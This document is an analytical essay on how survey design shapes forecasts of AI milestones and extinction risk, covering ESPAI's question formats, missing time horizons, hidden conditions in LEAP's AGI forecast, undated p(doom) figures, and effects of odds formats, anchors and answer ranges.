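In the survey on subjective experience, for example, the fixed-probabilities format accepted only a year as an answer, and the analysis excluded answers of 9999 or later. Both formats also asked how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would *never* exist. The average answer was 29% among AI researchers and 37% among the public, so the average forecast for any year should not exceed 71% for researchers or 63% for the public. In the fixed-probabilities format, the average curve had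 already reached 77% for researchers and 78% for the public by 2100. In the fixed-years format, the average answers for 2100 were 61% and 58%, which are below those limits.

The "never" averages pool respondents from both formats, so the comparison is rough, but rounding can't explain a 15-point excess among the public. Most people who have no truthful year to give for 90% seem to give one anyway, and this explanation has the best evidence of any. Dreksler and colleagues suspected this, and warned that the missing option may have made the years earlier and less reliable.

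Doubts about whether HLMI will ever arrive cannot fully explain the difference between the two ESPAI formats, because they have little bearing on when HLMI becomes 10% likely, and the formats differed by a factor of two there. ESPAI described 10% to respondents as "a small chance". Some of them may have named the first year in which HLMI seemed possible, when they would have put its probability at 2% or 3%. Dreksler and colleagues asked for the year in which the event was "10% likely", without calling that small, and their respondents did not reach 10% any sooner than when asked for a probability by a given year. Comparing the two labels within one survey would be an easy way to settle whether the label explains the difference.

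### Whether either format is more accurate

Grace and colleagues wrote in their paper on the 2016 survey that forecasting research gave no clear guidance on which format is more accurate. They still did not know after the 2023 survey, so they averaged the two. Averaging is reasonable when neither format is known to be more accurate, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects one of them. If missing "never" answers make the named years too early, the average is also too early, though by less.

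Psychologists have compared the formats using quantities that are certain to have a value, such as a country's population. In experiments published in 2004, Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin asked some people to produce a range for an unknown quantity at a stated level of confidence, and asked others to judge the probability that the quantity lay within a given range. People who produced their own ranges were badly overconfident, as their ranges were too narrow and missed the true value too often. Those who judged a given range showed almost no overconfidence.

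A respondent who names one year for a 10% probability and another for 90% has given a range that should contain the true date 80% of the time. Researchers' range for subjective experience in AI spanned 70 years when they were asked for years, against more than 170 when they were asked for probabilities. This looks very much like the same bias toward overly narrow ranges, but nobody can confirm that yet because the true date is unknown.

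Ali Abbas, David Budescu and colleagues compared the two formats more directly in 2008. When people were asked for probabilities at fixed values, their answers were slightly but consistently more accurate and more often in a logically possible order.

A larger and newer study seems at first to favor the opposite format. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, a 2024 poster by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, produced with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports on 1,147 people who forecast quantities such as the dollar-ruble exchange rate on a set day. In one format, participants divided 100% among five ranges, from "less than 80" rubles to the dollar up to "95 or more". In the other, they named the rates they thought had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not being exceeded. Everyone used one format for one set of questions and the other format for a second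 set, then answered both sets again in a later survey with the formats swapped.

The team wanted to know which format is better at identifying skilled forecasters. Naming values won easily:

| Measure | Probabilities for set ranges | Values for set probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of a person's accuracy across six questions (Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect) | 0.06 to 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.76 |
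| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Share of variation in accuracy that scores on other questions could predict | 17% | 66% |

Simulations by Zhu and colleagues suggest why. When the exchange rate lands where most people expected, nearly everyone who divided 100% among the ranges scores well, so the scores are a poor measure of skill. If it lands somewhere surprising, the only perfect scores go to reckless forecasters who put everything on an extreme range and got lucky. Scores for named values are much less prone to this problem because they distinguish forecasters who were slightly off from those who were far off.

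These results measure reliability, not accuracy. A format could sort good forecasters from bad ones while making all their forecasts too confident or too early. The study also scored the two formats with different formulas, so the scores cannot show which format was more accurate.

Naming values also confused people more. Some participants listed their five values in descending order, and others entered numbers that rose and then fell, as if drawing a bell curve. The abstract of the full preprint, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, confirms that errors and signs of misunderstanding were more common in this format. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, cite evidence that people with more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate. Part of this format's reliability advantage may come from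 the confusion, if people who misread the question score badly every time. Reanalyzing the data without the incoherent answers would show how much of the advantage remains.

AI researchers make such mistakes too, in both formats. Some ESPAI respondents wrote "2033" instead of a number of years, and Grace and colleagues converted these answers. Another 196 people, about 7% of the sample, gave at least one set of answers in which a milestone was less likely to be reached by a later date than by an earlier one. Seven of them gave probabilities that added up to exactly 100%, apparently because they thought they were dividing a total among the three dates. The team removed these answers, but it could not remove mistaken answers that happened to form a plausible curve.

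For quantities that must take some value, the evidence slightly favors asking for probabilities if the aim is an accurate and suitably uncertain forecast, and strongly favors asking for values if the aim is to find the best forecasters. An AI milestone, however, may never happen, and no experiment described here has compared the accuracy of the two formats on dates of such events. The possibility of "never" is a good reason to prefer asking for probabilities by set years, or at least to offer "never" as an answer when asking for a year.

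ESPAI could provide a direct test of which format produces more accurate forecasts. Its respondents forecast 39 narrow tasks, with the formats assigned at random. As laboratories complete more of those tasks, researchers can score each half of the sample separately.

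## Missing horizons, ignored horizons and hidden conditions

ESPAI's question about the probability of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly lasting loss of power, doesn't specify a time frame. The median answer in 2023 was 5%. In January 2024, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts, headlines reported, also without a time frame, that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

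### What 5% means over different periods

Suppose a disaster has the same chance, h, of happening in every year. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h)^T. The chance of disaster within T years is therefore:

P(T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

A researcher who answers 5% could have any period in mind. The table shows what three possibilities imply if the yearly risk is constant:

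| What "5%" covers | Risk per year | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next 10 years | 0.51% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| The next 30 years | 0.17% | 1.7% | 5% | 16% |
| The next 100 years | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5% |

Someone who means the next decade sees ten times as much risk per year as someone who means the next century.

Few people think the risk from AI is constant, however. Many expect little danger until machines reach some level of ability, then a dangerous period that ends when humans either lose control or learn how to keep it. Someone who expects that period to run from 2040 to 2060 should give a probability near zero for the next 10 years, and almost the same probability for 50 years as for 100. We can't convert their answer from one horizon to another unless we know when they expect the danger, so a survey has to ask about each horizon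 that matters.

### ESPAI's three extinction questions

In 2023 ESPAI also tried a version with a horizon. Each respondent saw one of three wordings, and Grace and colleagues report these results:

| Wording | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause the disaster (no horizon) | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
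| Human inability to control future AI causes it (no horizon) | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

Adding "within the next 100 years" lowered the mean by 1.8 points and did not change the median. Judging by the spread of the answers, the drop is about 1.7 standard errors, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to a drop of about four points.

Respondents may have ignored the horizon, or they may have read it carefully and thought that nearly all the risk falls within a century. Their other forecasts are compatible with the second explanation if they associate the danger with HLMI, which they gave a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. The forecasts fit that explanation much less well if respondents associate the danger with full automation of labor, which they gave a 50% chance only by 2116. In that case, a good part of the risk should lie beyond the century, and the horizon should have lowered the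 mean by much more than a ninth.

A century is too long to tell these readings apart. A 10-year version of the question, which ESPAI did not include, would separate them better. Respondents who expect the danger to arrive with HLMI in the 2040s should give a far lower number for 10 years than for 100, while those who ignore the horizon would answer 5% again.

In 2022, as in 2023, survey respondents rated the risk from human inability to control AI as likelier than the overall risk that includes it. The 2022 means were 20.5% for inability to control AI and 15.7% for the overall risk, and the medians were 10% and 5%, although only about 150 people answered each question.

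The doubled median exaggerates the difference. People round, mostly to 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few people in the middle change their answers. Of the 661 people who answered the question about control, 51.4% gave at least 10%. If ten of that 51.4% had answered below 10%, the median would have dropped below 10% too. The gap between the means is harder to explain by rounding, though the means still come from different groups of people.

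### Do people adjust for the length of the period?

Forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency provided a cleaner test. In early 2012, the organizers asked one random group how likely Syria's Assad regime was to fall within three months, and another how likely it was to fall within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. If the risk is 40% in each three-month period, the six-month figure should be 64%.

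Superforecasters gave 15% for the shorter period and 24% for the longer one, close to the 28% that a constant risk would imply. Since nobody saw both questions, they must have thought about the length of the period without a second horizon to remind them. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists this sensitivity among the skills that superforecasters acquired in the tournaments. The Syrian question was an extreme case, though. On other questions, ordinary forecasters adjusted for the period, but not enough.

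Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, suggest that people adjust probabilities too little for the time horizon because many judge a tendency instead, such as how aggressive a regime is. A regime is no more aggressive over ten years than over five, so the probability they give hardly changes.

The paper scores forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and whose borders would change. Participants gave probabilities for 5, 10 and 25 years together, with a reminder that the risk could not fall as the period grew. Their answers rose with the horizon, by an average of 4 percentage points between 5 and 10 years and another 8 between 10 and 25. But when the five-year answer was 10% or more, most of the later answers were lower than a constant risk would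 imply. Tetlock and colleagues think participants stayed too close to their first number, but acknowledge that a constant risk may be the wrong standard.

In 1997 they also asked 34 people how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table compares the average answers with what each group's 10-year figure would imply at a constant yearly risk:

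| Group | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists, answers | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Proliferation specialists, constant risk | 5% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
| Others, answers | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Others, constant risk | 13% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The specialists' averages are very close to the formula, and the other participants' rise far too slowly, but both comparisons need some caution. There were only 11 specialists, and the scale ran in steps of 10 points, so their 5% average must combine answers of zero with answers of 10% or more. Averages also rise more slowly than the formula when people disagree. In the extreme case, if 13% of a group were certain of nuclear war within ten years and everyone else were certain that it would never happen, the group's average would stay at 13% for every horizon without anyone having made a mistake.

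Some people give probabilities that move in the wrong direction as the time horizon lengthens. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* reports a survey in India that asked people about their chances of surviving 1, 5 and 10 years. As a group, they understood that survival becomes less likely over time, and the share who said they were certain to survive fell from 24% for one year to 14% for ten. Yet for any two periods, about a quarter of individuals gave themselves a higher chance of surviving the longer one. AI researchers do better, since only about 7% of ESPAI's respondents gave probabilities that moved in an impossible direction.

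ESPAI also contains some evidence that researchers pay attention to a horizon when they see more than one. It asked about 300 of them how likely technological progress was to become explosive within 2 years of HLMI, and within 30 years. The medians were 20% and 80%. A constant 20% chance every two years would give 96% after 30 years, so the medians rose a great deal with the horizon, though a little less than a constant chance implies. For AI becoming vastly better than humans at all professions, the medians were 10% and 60%, where a constant chance would give 79% after 30 years.

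People seem to neglect the time horizon most when they see only one. ESPAI presented its 100-year extinction question without other horizons, which makes it more plausible that some respondents ignored the horizon but doesn't show how many did.

Readers can also misunderstand a horizon. In *Interpretations of aftershock advice and probabilities after the 2013 Cook Strait earthquakes*, Doyle, McClure and colleagues (2020) describe how people who hear a probability for a period tend to expect the event toward its end and discount the risk today, although aftershock risk is highest at the start. Readers may similarly take a forecast of "10% within a decade" to mean that the event would happen near the end of the decade, even if the forecaster didn't mean that.

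### Conditions that drop out of the answer

A forecast may also depend on an assumption that disappears when someone quotes it. If A is the assumption and B is the event, the overall probability of B is:

P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A)

The survey that asks people to assume A obtains only P(B | A). The rest of the formula stays in the respondent's head.

ESPAI's date for HLMI is conditional on science continuing without major disruption. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 on that condition, but sees a 20% chance of a disruption that would prevent it, should put the overall chance at 40%.

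Respondents to another ESPAI question had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and judge how good or bad it would be for humanity in the long run. They divided 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They gave the worst outcome a mean of 9% and a median of 5%.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey, partly because of such questions. He told Scientific American that not every researcher takes it as given that HLMI will be built, and that almost any answer could be used to support alarming conclusions. His warning about how people quote the answers is fair, but it isn't a good reason to avoid the question, because a researcher who considers HLMI nearly impossible can consistently say that it would be very dangerous. And the 5% in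 the headlines came from the extinction question, which doesn't require respondents to assume HLMI. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who later regretted taking part, complained that the survey's scenarios were unclear about when the AI would achieve its capabilities, a problem that applies more directly to the 5% figure.

The answers also conflict. If AI can cause extinction only once HLMI exists, then assuming HLMI should raise the probability of extinction, or leave it unchanged for people who are sure HLMI is coming. Instead the mean was 9% with the assumption and 16.2% without it. Some respondents may think weaker AI could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Dividing 100% among several outcomes probably also lowered the share for the worst one. Nearly everyone answered both this question and one of the three extinction questions, so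 AI Impacts could count how many respondents gave the lower number when told to assume HLMI.

Adding an assumption to a survey question can spoil comparisons with the original. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience of a Harvard University talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They used ESPAI's extinction question, which has no time horizon, but told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer rose from between 40% and 60% to between 60% and 80%.

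Kestin and Soares compare this with the 5% median among AI researchers. They attribute the gap to an audience that chose to attend, the added assumption, a list of answer ranges in place of a blank box, and more than two years of progress in AI. The assumption alone could matter a lot. Someone who sees a 50% risk if companies proceed unimpeded, a 5% risk if governments step in, and an even chance of either would put the overall risk at 27.5%. Since everyone in the audience saw the assumption, its effect can't be separated from the others. Giving half the audience the original ESPAI wording would have measured the assumption's effect.

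*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views on 24 risks, handled both problems more carefully. Its questions gave a five-year horizon and stated what to assume about efforts to reduce the risks. Before the main survey, six people explained their reasoning aloud as they completed the questionnaire, which tested whether the assumption made sense and the horizon was suitable. Such a test can show that people understand a five-year horizon, but not whether their answers would change if the horizon were ten years.

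### LEAP's AGI forecast without its condition

The most misleading condition assumes that the event itself will happen. In spring 2026, LEAP asked its panel for the probability that AGI would exist before 2100, as decided by a majority vote of the panelists. The median expert gave 80%. LEAP then asked when AGI would arrive *if* it arrived before 2100. Under that condition, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

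The heading that Forecasting Research Institute put over this result gives 2050 as the experts' median forecast for AGI and leaves out the condition. A reader would naturally conclude that the experts see a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. But that 50% applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives before 2100, so the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5, or about 40%. The same multiplication gives the rest of the curve:

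| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is around 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is also about 40%.

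These are approximations, because the median probability and the median year may come from different people. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 100%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 20%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's own two answers gives overall chances by 2050 of 20%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%.

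In that example, the person most confident that AGI will come expects it latest. In practice, it seems more likely that the more confident panelists expect it sooner. If the panelists rank in the same order on both questions, multiplying the medians gives exactly the right answer. The institute could remove the doubt by multiplying each panelist's two answers and publishing the median of the products.

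The condition also affects comparisons with other surveys. LEAP's overall median is about ten years later than ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI. LEAP's conditional date of 2050 is only three years later, but ESPAI's date does not assume that HLMI will arrive by any particular year. Even the overall medians aren't directly comparable, because ESPAI assumes that science continues without disruption and the two milestones differ.

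The LEAP announcement also defines AGI twice. In the main text, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. A footnote defines it as a commercial system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best human is harder, but the footnote sets no cost limit, so it isn't clear which definition should produce the later date. The main-text definition appears beside the results and is probably the one the panelists used.

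### Horizons that move with the survey

"Within 20 years" meant by 2036 in the 2016 ESPAI and by 2043 in the 2023 survey, so answers to the same question can change even if nobody changes their mind. For example, a researcher might see no chance of some milestone before 2035, a 20% chance by 2040 and a 60% chance by 2050. Asked about the next 15 years, this researcher would say 20% in 2025 and 60% in 2035, and a chart of the two surveys would show confidence tripling.

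A question with a fixed date keeps the same deadline when it is repeated, but each new survey leaves less time for the event. This effect is usually easier to interpret than that of a moving deadline, because it lowers the forecast unless something else raises it. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, although 2040 was nine months closer. In the spring survey, LEAP also asked about AI's effects on the United States "over the next 20 years". If it repeats that question in 2027, the period will end a year later.

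A horizon can also start from an event. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, ESPAI's question about explosive progress after HLMI had the same medians, 20% for within 2 years and 80% for within 30. Over that time the forecast for HLMI moved 14 years earlier. Researchers evidently came to expect HLMI sooner but did not change their view of what would follow it. A question with calendar dates would have combined both views in one answer.

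### Undated "p(doom)" figures

AI researchers use "p(doom)" as slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The term reached a much larger public in September 2026, after a resignation post by an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected estimates from well-known people in the field:

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Horizon |
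|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | None given |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | "The risk" | None given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment researcher at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within the next decade |

Only Hubinger's estimate has a date, and Amodei's outcome could include disasters that leave most people alive. The percentages alone are therefore a poor basis for ranking the four, although they make Amodei look the most worried and Hubinger perhaps the least. Hubinger's 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, which would add up to 65% over a century if it stayed constant. If Hinton's 20% covers a century, his yearly risk is about a fifth of Hubinger's, but if it covers the next ten years, he is the more worried of the two.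 Axios gives no conditions for any of the four estimates, so it is also unclear whether they allow for governments slowing AI down.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, stated his conditions but gave no number. Axios quotes Christiano as expecting a permanent loss of control *if* companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and as saying that most people could die *if* that happens. To turn this into a high p(doom), a reader would have to guess how likely Christiano thinks each condition is.

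Axios also observes that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane. This compares the risk of a single flight with a risk that builds up over years. A passenger deciding whether to board needs to know the risk of that one flight, whereas a 10% risk spread evenly over a decade is roughly one chance in 35,000 per day. That is still an enormous risk when the outcome is the death of everyone.

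It will be clear by the autumn of 2036 whether the event in Hubinger's forecast has happened, but the other three estimates, as Axios quotes them, have no end date.

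## How response scales and answer options pull estimates

Every estimate that Axios collected from well-known people in AI was a percentage, and most surveys about AI risk also ask for percentages. The response format can matter even more than a missing end date. Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. When the institute later asked the same group for odds in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million.

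### The percent and 1-in-X experiment

The first survey used the tournament's standard questions. In the second, participants read ten examples of events with known odds. They included a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in X for each risk. These were the medians:

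| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Percentage | Odds | Percentage answer divided by odds answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| Any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

The event and the horizon were the same both times. Since 2% is 1 in 50, a consistent person would have written 50, but the typical participant wrote 30 million. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% risk of extinction means 160 million deaths on average, and a risk of 1 in 30 million means about 270. Almost any safety measure would be worth its cost if the risk were 2%, but very few would be if it were 1 in 30 million.

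The two surveys agree much more closely on AI's share of the total risk, which is 40% in the first and half in the second, although these are rough comparisons of medians. Respondents seem to have had some idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but little idea of how likely any of them is.

The second survey changed the response format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from the results which of the two lowered the estimates. The format may have lowered them because people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, in weather forecasts and opinion polls, and mostly see "1 in X" in connection with lotteries and freak accidents. Someone who thinks "very unlikely" may write whatever looks tiny on the scale provided. The examples could also have lowered the estimates, since anyone who has just read about a newborn's chance of becoming president can work out that an answer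 of 1 in 50 would make extinction 200,000 times more likely. Respondents had also already given a percentage, so some may have taken the second survey as a hint that their first answers were too high.

A better experiment would ask each person once and assign them at random to one of six versions. Half of the participants would answer in percent and half in odds. Within each half, a third would see no examples, a third would see only fairly common events, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6), and a third would see the original list. The examples would use the same units as the answers, so death by lightning would appear as 0.0003% in the percentage version. If people who saw odds without examples still gave a median near 1 in 50, the examples would have caused the drop. If they gave 1 in a million, the format alone could cause most of it. With 912 people, each version would have 152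 respondents, enough to detect effects this large.

The institute has tried one part of this. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes a further survey without the rarest examples. Several people chose the lowest odds still on the list, so the examples largely determined their answers. Karger isn't sure how to interpret this, since they may be badly calibrated or may only mean that the risk is very low. Either way, 1 in 30 million is a poor measure of what the public believes, because a list with a different rarest example would probably have produced a different median.

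### Number formats and comparison risks

Research on ordinary hazards suggests that the response scale itself affects estimates. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three experiments in which people estimated the likelihood of rare hazards on scales such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". Some participants also saw a risk ladder, which lists other dangers in order of likelihood, or a simpler set of comparison risks. The scale strongly affected the size of the estimates, and neither the ladder nor the simpler comparisons reduced that effect.

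One likely reason is that people with only a vague sense of a risk choose a number that looks about right. An answer of 100 means a risk of 1% on the first scale and 0.1% on the second. Answering 1,000 instead makes the risk ten times smaller on the first scale and ten times larger on the second.

The comparisons reduced gross overestimates of rare events and changed estimates for more common hazards less, so the examples in the institute's survey probably also contributed to the drop. But the experiments found no evidence that comparisons made people's numbers agree better with their ratings of the same hazards on other scales. The agreement should have improved if the comparisons had helped people express a stable belief.

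Denes-Raj and colleagues found in three experiments that people judge a rare event less likely when its probability is written as "1 in 20" than as "10 in 200", even though the two ratios are obviously equal. The experiments tested how people read a probability, not how they come up with one, so they don't explain a factor of 600,000. But they do show that changing the form of a number can affect how likely an event seems, even without a list of examples.

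Answers given as percentages may exaggerate small risks. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) summarizes earlier research in which people tended to overestimate the probability of rare events. Estimates of the size of small groups have a similar problem. In *Some notes on probability judgement*, djnavarro (2025) objects to a viral claim, based on a YouGov survey, that Americans think one in five people are transgender. djnavarro argues that nobody literally believes this, even if the survey answers appear to show it.

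A small pull toward the middle of the scale is enough to hide very large differences in belief. Suppose a respondent believes that the probability is b, but the answer ends up a fraction w of the way from b to 50%:

answer = (1 − w) × b + w × 50%

If w is 4%, someone who believes the risk is 1 in 30 million will answer 2.0%, and someone who believes it is 1 in 1,000 will answer 2.1%. These beliefs differ by a factor of 30,000, but most people would round both answers to 2%. This is only an illustration, and real respondents may not follow the formula.

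Odds in the form "1 in X" are awkward for large risks. If X is a whole number, the highest possible answers are 100%, 50% and 33%. A respondent who thinks the risk is 70% would have to write "1 in 1.43".

Researchers can't wait for the outcome to learn which format produces more accurate forecasts of human extinction. Karger's institute has been testing ways of asking about events whose frequency it can look up, and Karger demonstrated this in the interview. Rodriguez first guessed that a person's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million, then changed the guess to 1 in 70,000 after Karger mentioned that death by lightning was about 1 in 300,000. The right answer, according to Karger, is around 1 in 50,000. The comparison made this estimate more accurate, but Karger stressed that they don't yet know whether this happens on average. Findings about stings, which have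 a known death rate, also may not carry over to extinction by AI, which has no known rate. Karger proposes intermediate questions for which past rates are still some guide, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now.

### Are experts less affected?

The effect is probably smaller among the XPT's participants than among the public. Most of the specialists had already thought about these risks, so they had less need to make up a number on the spot, and superforecasters have far more practice expressing beliefs as probabilities.

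Karger said in 2024 that the institute hadn't yet tested the odds format on specialists or superforecasters. Even if the format affected specialists far less than the public, the effect could still be enormous. If switching to odds lowered their 3% median for AI-caused extinction by a factor of 1,000, which would be a much smaller drop than the public's, the new median would be about 1 in 33,000.

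In 2023, US podcast journalists asked Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Karger recalls that Khan wanted to be an optimist and then said "maybe like 15%". Evidently, someone can know a lot about technology policy and still not think 15% is high.

Although the tournament asked for percentages, superforecasters' median probability of extinction by AI before 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. Their median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The specialists' medians for the same dates were 0.02% and 3%. The percentage format therefore doesn't stop skilled forecasters from giving very small numbers, but they might give different numbers if asked for odds.

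The answers also varied widely within each group. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal shows that AI experts who answered in the same format gave estimates for the next few years ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, a factor of ten billion. For 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest.

Some of this spread is real disagreement about AI, but part of it probably comes from the difficulty of expressing a vague belief as a number, because it is hard to imagine what evidence would lead one person to 1 in 10 million and another to 1 in 10 billion. A good forecasting record does little to help with this. For example, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses steps of one percentage point, so forecasters there get no practice in telling a risk of 1 in 25,000 from one of 1 in 12,500. Karger and colleagues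 acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limits in predicting rare or unprecedented events.

Professional experience doesn't always help either. In Scotland, professional avalanche forecasters and the people who use their forecasts tended to overestimate the probability of triggering an avalanche at a given danger level. Both groups also underestimated how steeply the risk rises from one level to the next.

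After the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities as one of five research topics in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. By September 2024, an experiment led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Karger said that some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts of unlikely events, but that the result might not hold up. The institute's posts from July to November 2025 were about other projects, including biosecurity, forecasting by language models and the launch of LEAP. The claim that experts are protected is therefore still plausible but not supported by data.

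ESPAI would be a convenient place to test the effect of asking for odds. According to AI Impacts, about 95% of the 2023 respondents answered a question explicitly about extinction, and the survey already assigned its wordings at random. If half of those respondents had answered in odds, each format would have had more than 1,300 researchers.

### Numbers that act as anchors

A number can anchor an estimate even if it has nothing to do with the question. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

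In 1989, Scott Plous found the same pattern in estimates of the probability of nuclear war. People gave lower estimates if they had first considered whether the probability was above or below 1% than if they had first considered a figure of 90% or more.

The evidence on AI estimates is only indirect. Karger's bee-sting exercise had the same steps as the wheel experiment. Rodriguez heard a number, considered whether the answer was higher or lower, and then gave an estimate. But the lightning figure, unlike a spin of a wheel, contains real information about how often unusual accidents kill people. The ten examples in the 1-in-X survey may have informed people, anchored them, or both. A clean test would be to ask half of a group of AI researchers whether the chance of extinction is above or below 1%, and the other half whether it is above or below 60%, before asking everyone for an estimate.

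The tournament's background materials also supplied numbers, including earlier expert estimates where these existed. Karger recalls that some experts based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and that superforecasters asked why one philosopher's opinion should count as evidence. Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within the next century. Anchoring affects even people who think a number is worthless, so it needs a separate test from deliberate trust in Ord. Both tests have become harder to run since September 2026, when millions of people came across estimates of 10% and 20%, because many future survey respondents will already have one of those numbers in mind.

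### When 50% means "no idea"

Several surveys in the 1990s asked people about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and found a cluster of answers at 50%. Fischhoff (1999) reports two studies in which this cluster appeared when people filled in a number themselves and vanished when they chose from a scale with explicit options. Some people had apparently written 50 because they used "fifty-fifty" to mean they had no idea. The US Health and Retirement Study later asked some of its older participants who had given themselves a 50% chance of living to 75 whether they thought the two outcomes were equally likely or were just unsure. More than half said they were unsure.

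People who write 50% because they have no idea distort averages most for small risks. If 90 people give an average of 5% and another 10 write 50%, the overall average is 9.5%, nearly double. The median will usually change much less.

AI researchers probably used 50% this way when Dreksler and colleagues asked them to guess other experts' forecasts. The evidence from questions about extinction is more ambiguous. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey of the US public, the most common estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, while the median was about 15%. College graduates in the XPT gave 2%, less than a seventh of that median. A block of 50% answers could have raised the median in the Rethink Priorities survey, but the two surveys also differed in who took part.

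ESPAI is exposed to the same problem because respondents type their extinction estimates into a blank box. A list of options can help, but not if one of them invites the same answer. Before the Harvard talk, the median answer in Kestin and Soares's poll fell in the 40–60% range. People who chose that range may have held a considered view, or they may have clicked it because they had no view. The poll also asked how confident people were, so it should be possible to check whether those in the middle range were the least sure.

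### What people infer from answer ranges

People also treat the answer options as information. In 1985 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues published an experiment in which German adults reported how much television they watched each day. One group's options ranged from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", while the other's ranged from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". In the first group 16% said they watched more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% in the second. Respondents seem to have assumed that the middle of the list was typical and placed themselves relative to it.

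If people do this when reporting their own habits, which they can at least try to remember, they are even more likely to do it when estimating the probability of human extinction. A list of options from "less than 1 in a million" to "more than 1 in 100" suggests that sensible people disagree about very small numbers, while five equal ranges from 0% to 100% make 50% seem unremarkable.

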